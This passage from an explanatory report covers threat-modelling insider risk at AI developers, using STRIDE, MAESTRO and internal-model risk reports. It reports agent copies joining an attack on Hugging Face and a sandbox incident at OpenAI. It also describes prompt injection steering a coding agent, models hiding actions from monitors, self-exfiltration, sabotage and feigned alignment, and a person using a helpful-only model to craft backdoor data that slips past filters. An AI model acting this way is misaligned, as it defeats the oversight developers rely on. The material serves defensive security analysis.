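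The shared weights also weaken the two-person rule. If one copy writes a change and another approves it, both may overlook the same fault. Copies may also find willing partners more easily than dishonest employees do. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack on Hugging Face, over 90% quickly joined in. Some refused, so copies don't always act alike, but a company can't rely on such refusals.

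### One agent, three symbols

Suppose the example developer introduces a coding agent. It takes tasks from the training engineer and keeps notes for later tasks. It has its own account, which can read the labelled data, the weights and the internal wiki, and can change the training program.

The team now has trouble drawing it. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, points out that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. Three of the developer's choices are:

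| Drawn as | What the agent does | Types of threat | One question for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (outside party) | Opens stores with its own account | S, R | Could someone else use its login? |
| Process | Runs commands and changes the training program | S, T, R, I, D, E | Could it gain access to the release configuration? |
| Data source (store) | Supplies notes to later tasks | T, I, D | Could someone plant a false instruction in the notes? |

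A team asks six questions about the agent if it draws only the process, and 11 if it draws all three. Neither set covers what the agent might do with its authorized access, the same gap the team found when it drew employees. The thorough remedy is to treat the agent as a sixth role and repeat the original 74 questions for the agent, which raises the total for all roles from 370 to 444.

The attack tree gives a quicker answer. The agent can already read the weights, so copying them has a cost of 50, the same as for the training engineer. If an ordinary coding task leads the agent to the wiki page about the backup exemption, the cost falls to 5.

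The agent also changes what a trust boundary has to stop. The data contractor's text passes through intake as plain text, and the training process handles it only as data, but the coding agent might treat a sentence in it as an instruction. An outsider with no account could then direct an insider that has one. In Bishop Fox's example, an airline's website sends a travel-booking agent a reply telling it to skip the approval steps. The example developer could reduce this risk by using one agent to read the contractor's text, with no access to the weights, and a second agent to work on the training program without ever seeing the text.

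### MAESTRO's seven layers

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome). MAESTRO's inventor describes it in a post on the alliance's site, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025). He argues that STRIDE is a good starting point but neglects data poisoning, agents' unpredictable decisions and the ways agents affect one another. Poisoning fits under tampering, as STRIDE-AI showed. His point about interactions is stronger, and the Hugging Face incident supports it.

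The method divides an agent system into layers and lists typical threats for each. The questions below apply them to the coding agent.

| Layer | What it covers | Question about the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying model | Does it contain a backdoor? |
| 2. Data operations | Data that the agent stores or retrieves | Could someone tamper with its notes? |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkits used to build it | Does one of them contain malicious code? |
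| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The machines it runs on | Could an attacker get from there to the weights? |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | Could someone hide its actions from the monitors? |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls across all the other layers, including AI security tools | Could someone take over the AI tool that checks its code? |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, applications and other agents | Could another agent impersonate it? |

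The team first sorts the system into these layers and looks for threats in each. It then looks for threats that cross layers, ranks all the threats by likelihood and impact, plans defences, and keeps monitoring once they are in place. In Huang's example of a cross-layer threat, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and poisons the agent's stored data, which corrupts the next version of the model.

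Bishop Fox recommends using STRIDE for the wider system, including the people and trust boundaries, and MAESTRO to examine the agent more closely. If the booking agent in its article can edit the approvals database, STRIDE users would call the threat tampering. Bishop Fox assigns this threat to MAESTRO's layer 4 but elsewhere in the article discusses an agent with too many permissions under layer 6, so the layers evidently overlap as much as STRIDE's categories do.

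For insider risk, the main weakness is that nearly all of Huang's threats involve someone attacking or manipulating an agent. Misaligned goals appear among the cross-layer threats, but in his example they result from poisoned data. A team that relied on his lists might give little thought to an agent that misuses its access without any attacker, or to an employee who directs an agent to do harm.

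The June 2026 revision, Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), describes compromised agents as "embedded insider threats", although "compromised" still suggests an outside attacker. The revision, which the alliance released for open peer review, also expands the seven layers to ten. A companion paper, Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), places three of the ten under governance and accountability.

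The evidence for MAESTRO appears to consist of worked examples, such as Bishop Fox's booking agent and the Cloud Security Alliance's analysis of a Google protocol for communication between agents. Neither Huang nor Bishop Fox measures whether people find more threats with MAESTRO than with plain STRIDE. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, call MAESTRO a "conceptual map" and complain that companies have already deployed agents without corresponding threat models.

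### Risk reports on models used inside the company

AI companies often use their newest models internally before anyone outside can examine them. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a company write a risk report whenever it begins using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, with quarterly updates. They designed the format to suit California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU code already requires its signatories to guard against insider threats that include sabotage and "self-exfiltration" by models.

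Delaney and colleagues treat human insiders and misbehaving models as two sources of the same three harms: sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse such as a large cyberattack, and theft of the weights. For each source, the company would present evidence about means, motive and opportunity:

| Source | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human insider | How much more the internal model helps than public models do | Vetting and past security violations | Who can use which versions, and how the company monitors them |
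| Misbehaving model | Whether it could cause the harm and hide it | Tests that appear to offer an unwatched chance to misbehave, and past incidents | Its permissions, and trials in which models try to defeat the safeguards |

In an attack tree, means, motive and opportunity would sit under an AND node, so the company needs to rule out only one of them. Delaney and colleagues warn against relying on a lack of means, because models keep improving. They expect motive to matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because models sometimes only pretend to share their developer's aims.

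A person and a model can also complete the AND node together. Suppose the example developer's data engineer wants to plant a backdoor but doesn't know how to write examples that the data filter will miss. For testing, companies often keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual safety filters. Such a version could supply the missing skill and produce the examples in bulk, while the engineer would provide the motive and the access to the labelled data. This combination wouldn't appear in the company's access table, which doesn't show who can use which model. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report how many people can use versions with reduced safety filters and whether the company logs all their interactions.

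They recommend sending regulators the section on human insiders confidentially, because its contents could help a malicious employee. They also say companies should consider whether a misbehaving model could read the report. The example developer therefore can't keep its threat model on the wiki, because the coding agent can open it.

The proposal has gaps. It leaves out harm that models cause by mistake, which Pistillo and colleagues include. Companies would write the reports themselves, and the California and New York laws set no minimum standard for the plans that companies must follow. Delaney and colleagues say that evidence about opportunity is strongest when a company regularly tests its safeguards by attacking them. Even that may not be enough, since OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the July incident and could have reported in good faith that spring that the agents were isolated.
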